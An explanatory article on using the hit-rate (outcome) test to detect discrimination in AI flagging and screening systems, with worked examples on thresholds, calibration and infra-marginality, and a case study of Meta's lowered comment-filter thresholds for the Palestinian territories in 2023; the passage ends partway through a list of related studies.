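# The hit-rate test for discrimination in AI flagging and screening systems

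## How the hit-rate test works

The hit-rate test checks for discrimination in decisions about whom to search, investigate or stop. An analyst takes the cases that a decision-maker acted on, sorts them by group, and compares how often the action turned out to be justified. If searches of one group's cars turn up drugs or weapons less often than searches of other cars, the police may be searching that group on weaker evidence. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker, who developed it for employers and banks. Most economists call it the outcome test. The name "hit-rate test" comes from work on police searches, such as *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, a study of vehicle searches in Wichita.

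The same comparison applies to software that flags social media posts for breaking a platform's rules or benefit claims for possible fraud. This software also selects cases for action, and someone may later find out whether the flags were correct.

### From a score to a hit

In a flagging system, a model gives each case a score meant to track how likely it is to be a violation. The system flags cases that score at or above a threshold and passes the rest. Someone, such as a moderator reading a post or an investigator looking into a claim, then checks each flagged case and records a hit if it was a violation or a miss if it was not.

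Real systems are more complicated but follow similar steps. On Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Facebook, gives the example of a system against bullying and harassment in which the model removes the most obvious cases by itself and sends others to human labellers, whose verdicts also become training data.

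Human checking is becoming rarer. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which people still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as the final ruling on appeals over disabled accounts. When a model removes a post without human review, the hit-rate test can't use that removal until someone checks, on appeal or in an audit, whether it was a hit or a miss.

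The flag rate is the share of a group's cases that the system flags (in policing, the search rate). The hit rate is the share of a group's flagged cases that prove to be violations; machine-learning researchers call it precision or positive predictive value. The base rate is the share of all a group's cases, flagged or not, that are violations. An outsider can count flags and hits from records, but the base rate is harder to measure because it includes violations that nobody caught.

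Risk is the probability that a case is a violation, given the information available when the system flags or passes it. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, write it as R = Pr(Y = 1 | X), where X is the information and Y equals 1 if the outcome in question occurs. A risk of 30% means that about 30 of every 100 posts that look the same to the system break the rules. Risk depends on the information the system uses, so the same post might carry a 30% risk for a model that processes only the caption and a 90% risk for one that also processes the picture. A group's risk distribution is how its cases are spread across levels of risk, and the average of that distribution is the group's base rate.

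### Why unequal flag rates prove little

The obvious way to look for discrimination is to compare flag rates across groups, which statisticians call the benchmark test. In California in 2023, for example, police carried out a search in 19% of their stops of Black people, 14% of their stops of Hispanic people and more than 20% of their stops of Native American people, according to the California Policy Lab's *Racial Disparities in Searches During Police Stops*.

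Gaps like these may arise because officers set a lower bar for searching some groups, or because stops of those groups more often give grounds for a search. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes the same ambiguity in lending. If a bank approves white applicants more often than minority applicants, it may be biased, or the minority applicants may on average be less creditworthy. Researchers call this the "qualified pool" or "denominator" problem. A fair comparison would be between equally qualified applicants, but the analyst usually does not know who they are.

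Analysts can try to adjust by comparing only applicants with the same income and credit history, or only posts on the same topic. This works if they have all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they rarely do. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives the example of evasive behaviour. Suppose evasiveness is more common in one group and is a reliable sign of carrying contraband, but police records leave it out. The benchmark test may then indicate discrimination where there is none.

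### Becker's argument

Becker got around this by looking at what happens after the decision. In a 1957 book, Becker had treated prejudice as a taste that people indulge at a cost. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) builds on Becker's insight that people who discriminate behave as though they would give up money to do so. If prejudice costs money, the cost should be visible in the results.

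Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, applied this to mortgages. Becker thought studies should test for discrimination by checking whether loans to minority borrowers were more profitable than loans to white borrowers. Studies of the time instead compared approval rates for minority and white applicants with similar incomes and credit backgrounds. A discriminating bank accepts some white applicants who are only just worth lending to, and turns away Black applicants with the same prospects. The barely profitable loans lower the average profit on loans to white borrowers, and the bank makes no such loans to Black borrowers. Discrimination therefore makes the bank's loans to Black borrowers more profitable on average.

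If banks discriminate against minorities, the loans they approve for minorities should default less often, not more. The R Street Institute's *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact* quotes Becker calling this a paradox. The institute, a think tank, uses the argument to defend lenders, and holds that equal or higher default rates mean there is no problem. That conclusion depends on the same assumptions as an accusation of discrimination based on lower default rates.

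Discrimination lowers the hit rate of police searches, whereas it raises the repayment rate of loans. People want loans, so a bank discriminates against a group by holding its applicants to a stricter standard, and those it approves repay more often. An officer discriminates by applying a laxer standard, because people want to avoid being searched, and the searches then find contraband less often. *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices* (Ayres, 2002) argues in legal terms that less productive searches of minorities are evidence that police require less probable cause to search them. In the California data for 2023, searches found contraband or evidence 27% of the time overall and 30% of the time for White people, the highest rate of any group. By Becker's reasoning, police were searching White people on stronger evidence than they had for any other group.

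Flagging a post or a benefit claim is like a search in this respect, and so is refusing a benefit. Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, discuss US disability insurance examiners, who refuse women more often than men. If the examiners refuse women on weaker grounds, a larger share of refused women than of refused men will be unable to work, and a smaller share should later have jobs. Here the refusal is the flag, and a refused applicant who later works is a hit.

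### Why the hit rate follows the threshold

Gaebler and Goel, following Becker, define discrimination as a double standard. The decision-maker acts on a case from group g when its risk R reaches a threshold t_g, and discriminates if the thresholds differ between groups. Bank and police records don't show t_g, so the hit rate has to serve as a proxy for it.

A group's hit rate is the average risk of its flagged cases, or E[R | R ≥ t]. If the threshold t is lowered and the cases stay the same, every flagged case stays flagged, and any new ones have lower risk than the ones already flagged. This raises the flag rate and lowers the hit rate, unless no new cases are flagged.

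In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 posts and identical risk distributions. The system flags group A's posts when their risk is above 50% and group B's when it is above 25%.

| Risk of each post | Posts in each group | Expected violations | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | pass | pass |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | pass | flag |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | flag | flag |

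Group A gets 100 flags and 80 hits, a hit rate of 80%. Group B gets 300 flags and 140 hits, a hit rate of 47%. The whole difference comes from group B's 200 extra flags on posts at 30% risk, which add 60 hits and 140 false alarms. Both groups break the rules at the same rate, 15.4%, yet group B receives 160 wrongful flags and group A receives 20. Group B's lower threshold also misses fewer violations, 14 compared with 74 for group A.

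The two hit rates show which group's threshold is higher, but not by how much. The system would flag the same 100 posts whether Group A's threshold was 35% or 75%.

A small change to the example shows the hit-rate test's advantage over comparing flag rates. If both groups have the 50% threshold and group A has another 1,000 posts at 2% risk, group A's flag rate is 5% and group B's is 10%. The benchmark test then indicates discrimination against group B, although the system applies the same threshold to both groups. The hit rate is 80% in both. The extra posts lower group A's base rate from 15.4% to 8.7%, but they don't affect its hit rate because they all fall below the threshold and aren't flagged.

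### What the inference takes for granted

The step from a lower hit rate to a lower threshold rests on three premises:

- The system flags cases by a threshold on risk.
- The groups' risk distributions above the threshold are alike.
- The people who check flagged cases record hits equally well in every group.

According to Canay and colleagues, the risk threshold may differ between groups and between individual judges or officers, but it must not vary with anything else that the analyst cannot see. Suppose a platform flags posts with large audiences at a lower risk threshold because they would do more harm. If group B's members have more followers, their hit rate can fall even though no rule mentions their group. Canay and colleagues show that such hidden considerations can invalidate an outcome test even when they are independent of group membership.

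Police data have a version of this problem, because procedure requires some searches regardless of what the officer suspects. The California Attorney General's *California Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board Releases Report on 2024 Police Stop Data* summarises figures in which non-discretionary searches found contraband 26% of the time and searches based on consent alone 20%. A group with an unusual mix of the two would have an unusual hit rate for that reason alone. Consent searches suit the test better because an officer chose to ask. These searches found contraband less often on people whom officers perceived as Black or Native American than on those they perceived as White or Pacific Islander. The check can be more direct with software, because an auditor can read the flagging rule and set aside cases that arrived by another route, such as user reports or random samples.

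The threshold must also apply to the actual probability, not to a poor estimate of it. Low and Pistaferri simulate disability claims in which men and women have identical distributions but women face a tougher standard: examiners refuse a woman if they estimate her chance of being disabled at 50% or less, and a man only at 41% or less. The hit-rate test misses this difference, because 57% of refused applicants in each group go on to work. It fails because the examiners' estimates are so poor that, with the numbers chosen for the simulation, an applicant given a 5% chance of being disabled is actually disabled about three times in four. When estimates are this inaccurate, changing the threshold may not move the hit rate in the expected direction.

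The test assumes that the two groups' risk distributions are similar above the threshold. This is a weaker assumption than similarity overall, as the 1,000 extra posts showed, but it is still a strong one. If one group's flagged cases include more near-certain violations, equal thresholds will produce unequal hit rates. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. An operator with risk estimates for both groups can check for it by plotting the distributions, but outsiders who have only totals cannot.

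How hits are recorded matters because each hit is somebody's judgement. If moderators tend to mistake one group's harmless jokes for abuse, they inflate that group's hit rate, which can hide a lower threshold for flagging the group. A second set of reviewers who know better how the group talks could re-check a sample of these judgements.

Even when all three premises hold, the test addresses only one of the two kinds of discrimination that economists distinguish. In taste-based discrimination, which Becker studied, the decision-maker estimates risk in the same way for everyone but sets different thresholds for different groups. In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow analysed in the early 1970s, the threshold is the same but group membership enters the estimate of risk, so two people with otherwise identical files can get different decisions. Ayres warns that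 outcome tests are poorly suited to detecting statistical discrimination. For example, a fraud model could use claimants' nationality as an accurate predictor, apply one threshold to everybody, and flag some people it would have cleared if their nationality were different, all without producing a gap in hit rates.

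## What a lower flagging threshold means when a model makes the decision

Analysts can only infer a police officer's threshold from the results of searches. A model's threshold is a number that somebody chose and wrote down, so an auditor with access can look it up for each group. But comparing these numbers can replace the hit-rate test only if a given score means the same thing in every group, and often it doesn't.

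### The score and the probability behind it

Bakalar and colleagues distinguish between two thresholds. The decision threshold t is the score at which the system starts flagging. The implied threshold is the probability of a violation among cases that score exactly t, or E[Y | s = t], where s is the score and Y equals 1 for a violation. If the scores are calibrated, so that cases scored 0.8 turn out to be violations 80% of the time in every group, the two thresholds are equal. But scores may not be calibrated, and some models, such as support vector machines, produce scores that don't even fall between 0 and 1.

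Suppose a platform flags every post that scores 0.8 or more. Among posts scoring exactly 0.8, 80% of group A's break the rules, but only 50% of group B's do. The platform uses the same decision threshold for both groups, but the implied threshold is lower for group B.

The platform could have produced the same gap openly by using calibrated scores and flagging group B's posts that scored 0.5 or higher. The table compares these two routes with a third, in which the platform knows its scores overstate group B's risk and raises that group's threshold to compensate. In the table, 80% of group B's posts scoring 0.95 are assumed to be violations.

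| Arrangement | Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Implied threshold for A | Implied threshold for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores, separate cut-offs | 0.80 | 0.50 | 80% | 50% |
| Scores overstate B's risk, one cut-off | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 50% |
| Scores overstate B's risk, separate cut-offs | 0.80 | 0.95 | 80% | 80% |

An auditor who compared only the cut-offs would clear the platform that flags members of group B on weaker evidence without disclosing it, and would accuse the platform that had corrected its scores.

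Scores can overstate a group's risk because of the words its members use. Bakalar and colleagues mention a toxic-comment classifier, built by Google's Jigsaw unit, that labelled innocuous comments as toxic when they contained words such as "gay" or "muslim". The system improved overall after Jigsaw's researchers added neutral sentences with these words to the training data. Until then, people who used such words about themselves would have faced a lower implied threshold than everyone else, although nobody had set a separate cut-off for them.

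A check of the model's overall calibration can miss this. In the example, if nine in ten of the posts scoring 0.8 come from group A, 77% of all posts at that score are violations. That is close enough to 80% that the model looks well calibrated unless the figures are split by group.

### The costs behind a threshold

Where the threshold ought to be depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Take a post with probability p of breaking the rules. If the system flags it, there is a 1 − p chance of a false alarm. If the system passes it, there is a p chance of a miss. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost c. Flagging then costs 1 − p on average and passing costs cp, so flagging is cheaper when

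cp > 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + c).

The threshold that minimises total harm is therefore 1/(1 + c). Bakalar and colleagues reach the same result by adding up the harm from all false alarms and misses and minimising the total. In one of their examples, a doctor considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, so c is 4 and the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of having cancer is above 20%. In the other, a spam filter's operator considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, so c is 0.1 and the filter should remove only posts with at least a 91% chance of being spam.

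The formula can also be reversed to find the cost ratio that would justify an implied threshold p: c = (1 − p)/p. In the two-group example, c is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for group A and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for group B. The platform is acting as if a wrongful flag were as bad as four missed violations in group A, but only one in group B.

The formula does not include the base rate. The base rate affects how many of a group's posts are risky enough to flag, but once the system has an accurate probability for a particular post, the share of other posts that break the rules does not change how harmful a mistake on that post would be. In the chemotherapy example, 26% of the women and 22% of the men have the cancer, yet the 20% threshold is optimal for both.

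Equal thresholds can still produce unequal error rates. The doctor's rule misses 22% of the women's cancers and 43% of the men's, because a larger share of the men with cancer are in low-risk categories. To equalise those rates, the doctor would have to treat some men whose risk is below 20% or leave some women whose risk is above 20% untreated. By the doctor's own weighing of harms and benefits, that would make at least one group worse off.

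Bakalar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical platform where one group posts more bullying than another. If a bullying post is equally harmful whichever group it comes from, and a wrongful removal is equally bad for members of either group, both groups should have the same implied threshold. The system will remove more of the first group's posts, but it shouldn't remove them on weaker evidence.

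### Why one group's threshold might be lower

A gap in implied thresholds can come from hostility of the kind Becker studied. If whoever sets the thresholds cares only a quarter as much about false alarms in group B as in group A, then a miss in group B counts four times as much relative to a false alarm. This raises c for group B from 0.25 to 1 and lowers its threshold from 80% to 50%, which is the gap in the example.

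The gap can also be a mistake. The operator may want an 80% standard for everyone and wrongly believe that a score of 0.8 meets it. Bakalar and colleagues point out that many real systems make decisions through heuristics, inertia and possibly mistakes, without anyone having weighed the costs. In that case, a c of 1 for group B describes only what the operator would have to believe for the decisions to make sense, not anyone's actual values.

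Someone may also have deliberately decided that mistakes harm some groups more than others. If a cancer is more aggressive in women, missing it does them more harm, and the doctor should treat women at a lower probability. A court system might instead raise the threshold for groups that later suffer harsher penalties for having a record, because it judges false alarms more harmful to them. Moderation is harder to judge than medicine because a wrongful removal mainly harms the author and a missed violation mainly harms readers, whereas both kinds of medical mistake harm the patient.

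An auditor can find miscalibration by comparing scores with outcomes in each group. Hostility is much harder to distinguish from a considered judgement about costs, because both act through c and can lead to identical decisions. The auditor needs other evidence, such as the reasons the operator gave at the time and whether it applied the same reasoning to other groups in the same position.

### Meta's comment filter in October 2023

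Meta used openly different cut-offs during the first weeks of the Israel-Gaza war. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, Wall Street Journal, 2023) reported that managers turned up the automatic filters. A Meta manager said that comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so the company turned the filters up again, "but only there".

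The US senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the Journal's figures in a letter to Meta's chief executive dated 14 December 2023. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only when its system rated it at least 80% certain to break the rules. It cut this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023) lists Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories as the places covered by the cut to 40%. The Journal described the changes as part of "temporary risk response measures", which Meta had also used in earlier wars and during the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

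Employees objected in an internal forum for Muslim staff. Meta was publicly promising to apply its policies equally around the world, and one employee wrote that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment". According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarizes the Journal's story, a Meta spokesperson said that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, and that Meta had to lower the threshold in the Palestinian territories to match the results in other places.

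Later accounts confirm the change but give no new figures. In March 2024, Warren wrote a second letter, this time with Senator Bernie Sanders. It said that Meta had admitted lowering the confidence level at which it acted automatically, but had not acknowledged setting it lower for the Palestinian territories than for the rest of the region (Office of Elizabeth Warren, 2024). That December, the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* described leaked documents about a change that toughened the moderation of Palestinians' comments on Instagram. They included messages in which an engineer worried about "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the measure and said it had been a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories. It also said that it had since reversed the policy changes made at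 the start of the war, but did not say when it had done so.

Accounts of this episode sometimes confuse it with a separate change to the model that detects graphic violence, which the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision describes. Meta told the board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, that it had lowered the confidence thresholds for removing violent and graphic content that originated in Israel and Gaza, in all languages. The board's account does not suggest that the threshold was lower for Gaza than for Israel. As of 11 December 2023, Meta had not restored the old thresholds. Reuters' *Meta says it’s stepping up misinformation enforcement during Israel-Hamas war* (2023) reported another lowered threshold, for the technology that stops borderline posts from spreading widely.

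The graphic-violence change reflected a deliberate judgement about costs. Meta prioritised safety and accepted that it would remove more harmless posts by mistake. The board agreed that a crisis can justify such temporary measures, but not for graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. In the formula's terms, the board thought Meta had set c too high for these posts. The case concerned a video of dead and injured people near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, which Meta's systems had removed automatically. The lower threshold may not have caused this removal, since Meta had also rejected the user's appeal automatically on the ground that its classifiers showed "a high confidence level".

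Meta has since moved in the opposite direction, in effect putting more weight on avoiding false alarms. Under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", it switched off a large part of its automated detection of harmful content, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

### Whether more violations justified a lower cut-off

Meta said it lowered the cut-off to 25% because a larger share of comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules. If the scores were calibrated, that does not justify the change. A calibrated model would already have given more of those comments high scores, so the old 80% cut-off would have hidden more of them. Lowering the cut-off also hid comments that were less likely to be violations, including those scored at 25%, three out of four of which would not break the rules.

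A cut-off of 80% corresponds to a c of 0.25, 40% to 1.5, and 25% to 3. If the scores were calibrated, the weight Meta gave to a missed violation relative to a false alarm would have been twice as high for the Palestinian territories as for Israel or Lebanon, and twelve times as high as before the war.

If Meta instead wanted the same share of visible comments to be hateful everywhere, it would have needed a lower cut-off wherever the base rate was higher. But then more harmless comments would have been hidden because of what the commenters' neighbours wrote. Meta could have argued that a hateful comment does more damage when it is one of hundreds, or when it might lead to violence within days. That would be a reason to raise c, and perhaps a good one, but Meta would have needed to explain why a comment from Gaza was more harmful than a similar one from Israel.

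Meta does not seem to have publicly made a better defence of the lower cut-off. A model calibrated before 7 October would have learned how often comments with certain features broke the rules in peacetime. If violations then became much more common, a comment that the model scored at 25% might have had a far higher chance of being a violation. The scores would understate the risk, and a lower cut-off could keep the actual standard where it had been.

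We can use odds to calculate how large the surge would have to be. The odds of a violation are the number of violating comments for each harmless one, or p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a comment is a violation equal the overall odds multiplied by a factor that measures how much more common its features are among violating comments than among harmless ones. If the surge changed only the base rate, this factor stayed the same, and the odds at every score rose by the same multiple.

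A score of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, and a score of 25% to odds of one third. Lowering the cut-off from 80% to 25% therefore kept the standard unchanged only if the odds of a violation had risen twelvefold. For the cut to 40%, which corresponds to odds of two thirds, they must have risen sixfold. The table gives the actual probability of a violation at each lower cut-off for different increases in the odds.

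| Rise in the odds of a violation | Actual probability at a score of 40% | Actual probability at a score of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% |
| Twofold | 57% | 40% |
| Sixfold | 80% | 67% |
| Twelvefold | 89% | 80% |

Equal treatment across the region is a less demanding test than an unchanged standard. The 25% cut-off in the Palestinian territories was equivalent to the 40% cut-off elsewhere if the odds had risen by twice as large a factor there. For example, if the odds had doubled in the Palestinian territories and not risen elsewhere, the implied threshold would have been 40% in both. If the odds had risen sixfold in both, it would have been 67% in the Palestinian territories and 80% elsewhere.

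A twelvefold rise in the odds that a comment breaks the rules is large but not impossible. If 1% of comments broke the rules before the war, nearly 11% would have to break them afterwards. Odds compare violating comments with harmless ones, so a general increase in commenting doesn't raise them. If people wrote twice as many harmless comments as before, violating comments would have had to increase 24-fold.

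The public figures on the surge are too rough to show whether this happened. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, but doesn't make clear whether this means all comments or only violating ones. If violating comments rose that much and harmless ones didn't rise at all, a comment scored at 25% actually had a 63% to 77% chance of breaking the rules, not far below the old standard. An AFP report carried by LBC Group says Meta removed or covered about 795,000 posts in Arabic and Hebrew in the three days after the attack, seven times the usual daily volume. That number combines two languages, leaves out how many harmless posts there were, and may partly reflect the lower thresholds.

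The calculation also assumes that people kept writing the same kinds of harmless and hateful comments, only in different proportions, which is doubtful during a war. Meta acknowledged hiding some comments with the Palestinian flag emoji in contexts it considered "offensive", according to The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023). If the war led many people to post flags and messages of support that the model wrongly gave high scores, the risk at a given score would have risen less than the base rate suggests, and might have fallen. New insults missing from the model's training data would have had the opposite effect, because those violations would have received low scores.

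The reported percentages may not have been accurate probabilities even before the war. The Journal found that Meta's tools performed poorly on the Palestinian Arabic dialect, so a score of 25% may have corresponded to a different actual probability in the Palestinian territories than in Egypt.

Meta's changes don't look much like an attempt to correct stale scores. According to the Journal, managers halved the cut-off, then lowered it again in one place because hateful comments were still getting through. Stale scores would let more violations through, but so would a rise in violations, even if the scores were accurate. To tell which it was, Meta would have had to check how many of the hidden comments broke the rules.

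### The missing hit rates

Meta does not appear to have published hit rates by group for these comments. Warren's letters requested much of what an outsider would need. They asked for every change of threshold for a particular country or territory in the past five years, including the level, the language, the reason and the number of posts affected. They also asked what percentage of posts Meta had found on appeal to have been wrongly taken down, separately for Arabic and English posts from Palestine and Hebrew and English posts from Israel. Appeal results would have been an imperfect substitute for hit rates because only some users appeal. The second letter cites more than 300 cases in which Human Rights Watch found that users could not appeal a restriction on their account.

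According to The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024), Meta replied in January 2024 with a six-page letter. In it, Meta disclosed that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million pieces of content in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after 7 October, but it did not break down the total by language or market. Even a full breakdown would have given only counts of flags, not hit rates.

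Meta may not have had the figures for Hebrew at all. *Israel/OPT* (Paul, 2024) reported that Meta had a system for evaluating its moderation of Arabic content but none for Hebrew. Shtaya adds that Meta was not running its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked data. If so, the 40% cut-off in Israel would have done little about hateful comments in Hebrew.

Better data on base rates also look unlikely. In *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024), the Oversight Board urged Meta to track how often posts attack particular protected groups, such as Jews or Muslims. Meta (2025) said in its final update that it would take no further action, citing limited resources and other priorities. Such tracking might have shown how much some kinds of hatred actually rose during the war. It could not have supplied the missing hit rates, because it would have sorted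 posts by whom they attacked rather than by who wrote them.

If Meta kept the scores and the text of the hidden comments, it could still check whether it hid Palestinian comments on weaker evidence. The most useful comparison would be between comments from the Palestinian territories that scored just above 25% and comments from the rest of the region that scored just above 40%. Moderators who know the relevant dialects could judge both sets, and Meta has had a system for sending Arabic content to such moderators since November 2024. If the two sets broke the rules equally often, Meta applied the same standard of evidence in both places despite the different cut-offs. If the Palestinian comments broke the rules less often, Meta hid them on weaker evidence.

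## Why equal thresholds can produce unequal hit rates

A comparison of comments just above two cut-offs includes only borderline cases. A hit rate also includes violations so obvious that any plausible threshold would catch them, so a group with more of these can have a higher hit rate at the same threshold.

### The margin and the average

Economists call a flagged case marginal when its risk only just reaches the threshold, and infra-marginal when its risk is higher. The threshold concerns the marginal cases, because those are the ones a slightly higher threshold would leave unflagged. The problem of infra-marginality is that the hit rate averages over both kinds of case, so it can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

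If R is a case's risk and t is the threshold, the hit rate splits into two parts:

E[R | R ≥ t] = t + E[R − t | R ≥ t]

The last term is the average excess, which is the average number of percentage points by which flagged cases exceed the threshold. An analyst who treats a gap in hit rates as a gap in t assumes that the average excess is the same in both groups.

Simoiu and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, using an example in which each race has two types of driver whom officers can easily tell apart. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, so their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. The threshold is the same for both groups, but searched white drivers exceed it by an average of 65 percentage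 points and searched Black drivers by 40.

The officers in this example do not discriminate, since they would search a driver with a 50% risk whatever the driver's race.

Some economists have argued that the excess should disappear in practice. Simoiu and colleagues describe a 2001 model by Knowles and colleagues in which drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the chance of a search. If officers search one type of driver more because that type carries contraband more often, those drivers respond by carrying it less often. This continues until every type that officers search is equally likely to have contraband. Every search is then marginal, so the hit rate equals the threshold.

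Critics object that the model requires drivers to know exactly how likely the police are to search them. It seems even less suited to content moderation, where many people break a rule without realising it, but it might fit professional spammers, who can test what gets through and adjust.

### When base rates differ

Suppose a platform flags every post with a risk above 25%. Group A has the 1,000 posts from the earlier example, and group B has fewer posts that are almost certainly violations.

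| Risk of each post | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 780 | pass |
| 30% | 200 | 200 | flag |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | flag |

The system flags 300 of group A's posts, of which 140 break the rules, and 220 of group B's, of which 76 do. The hit rates are 47% for group A and 35% for group B. The system treats posts with the same risk identically, yet the hit-rate test indicates discrimination against group B. The benchmark test indicates discrimination against group A, because the system flags 30% of group A's posts and 22% of group B's.

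The base rates here are 15.4% and 9.2%. The average of a group's risk distribution is its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have identical risk distributions, whatever information the system uses (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*).

Two groups with different base rates can still have the same hit rate, as in the earlier example with 1,000 extra low-risk posts. A difference in base rates leads to unequal hit rates only when it changes the mix of risks above the threshold.

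Base rates vary a lot between real groups of users. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label random samples of 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages, all posted within the same 24 hours in September 2022. They found 181 hateful tweets in French, 58 in English and 32 in Portuguese, or base rates of about 0.6%, 0.2% and 0.1%.

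Hit rates also depend on how a platform defines hate speech. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of tweets from the same day, classed 1.0% of German tweets as hateful, about four times the share in the later study. Much of the difference is probably because *HateDay* counted attacks on political groups, which made up 66% of the German hate speech, while the later study applied Twitter's own policy. A platform that changes its definition can therefore change the gap between two groups' hit rates without treating either group more strictly.

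### When the system has weaker information about one group

Hit rates can differ even when base rates are equal, because groups can differ in separability, which is how well the available information distinguishes violations from harmless cases. In the next example, both groups have a base rate of 10% and a threshold of 30%, but the model separates violations from harmless posts much better in group A.

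| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk posts, which pass | 900 at 1.1% | 800 at 2.5% |
| High-risk posts, which the system flags | 100 at 90% | 200 at 40% |
| Flag rate | 10% | 20% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 40% |
| Wrongful flags | 10 | 120 |
| Missed violations | 10 | 20 |

Group B's 200 high-risk posts might all contain an insult that friends also use as a joke. The insult is abuse in 80 of them and banter in 120, but the model cannot distinguish the two, so each post has a 40% risk of being abuse. If the model used context to distinguish them as well as it does for group A, group B's hit rate could rise to 90% without any change in the threshold.

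In this example, the benchmark test and the hit-rate test both wrongly suggest that group B faces a lower threshold. Members of group B do have a real grievance, because they receive twelve times as many wrongful flags. Using a model that works worse for them may be unfair, but that is a separate question from whether the platform requires less evidence to flag them.

Weak information can also reduce the number of flags. If the model had no information about group B's posts except the base rate, it would give each post a 10% risk and the system would flag none of them. The effect depends on whether the cases the model can't tell apart score above or below the threshold.

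Real risk distributions are smoother than two or three blocks of posts. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* describes a simple model of them in which each case has a signal. The signals of harmless cases and violations follow bell curves of the same width, with the violations' curve centred higher. Bayes' rule converts each signal into a risk, so the base rate and the distance between the curves determine the whole risk distribution.

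The usual measure of that distance is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gives a stronger signal than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation. The table applies this model with a 30% threshold throughout. Its last column gives the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the system flags.

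| Base rate | AUC | Flag rate | Hit rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 10.5% | 60% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 0.92 | 4.3% | 56% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 4.9% | 41% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 0.98 | 10.8% | 79% | 2.6% |

Halving the base rate lowers the hit rate by about four points, while reducing the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76 lowers it by 19. With risk distributions like these, an analyst who finds a large gap in hit rates at equal thresholds should suspect unequal separability before unequal base rates.

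### Languages, dialects and weaker classifiers

A classifier is likely to be worse at separating violating posts from harmless ones in a language or dialect that was rare in its training data. Tonneau and colleagues' random samples give some of the best evidence, because they include hateful and harmless tweets in the proportions in which people post them. For each language, the 2026 study tested widely used public classifiers and reported the best one's average precision, which is the average hit rate over all possible cut-offs, with each cut-off weighted by how many additional violations it catches.

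Perspective, a commercial tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, was the best of these classifiers in all eight languages. Its average precision was 0.31 for French, 0.28 for Spanish, 0.11 for English, 0.08 for Arabic and 0.02 for Turkish. Average precision tends to be higher where the base rate is higher, so these numbers don't measure separability alone. But French and Turkish have similar base rates, with 181 and 151 hateful tweets in their samples. A random ranking would score about 0.006 for French and 0.005 for Turkish, so Perspective scored roughly 50 times chance in French and four times chance in Turkish.

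Turkish is an extreme case, because Perspective did not officially support it. English did worse than Spanish or French despite being better resourced. Platforms' internal models may perform differently from these public ones.

The mistakes resemble those in the hypothetical example. On average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by score were offensive but not hateful, meaning they contained insults or swearing but did not attack a protected group. *HateDay* found that offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese, and that they made up a larger share of the highest-scored tweets where this ratio was higher. A classifier that confuses rudeness with hatred will therefore have a lower hit rate in a community where people swear a lot, even at the same threshold.

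Other recent studies find similar gaps, though few of them measure hit rates in realistic samples:

- *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested models that screen conversations with AI systems. They scored highest in English, and this performance did not carry over to low-resource African languages.
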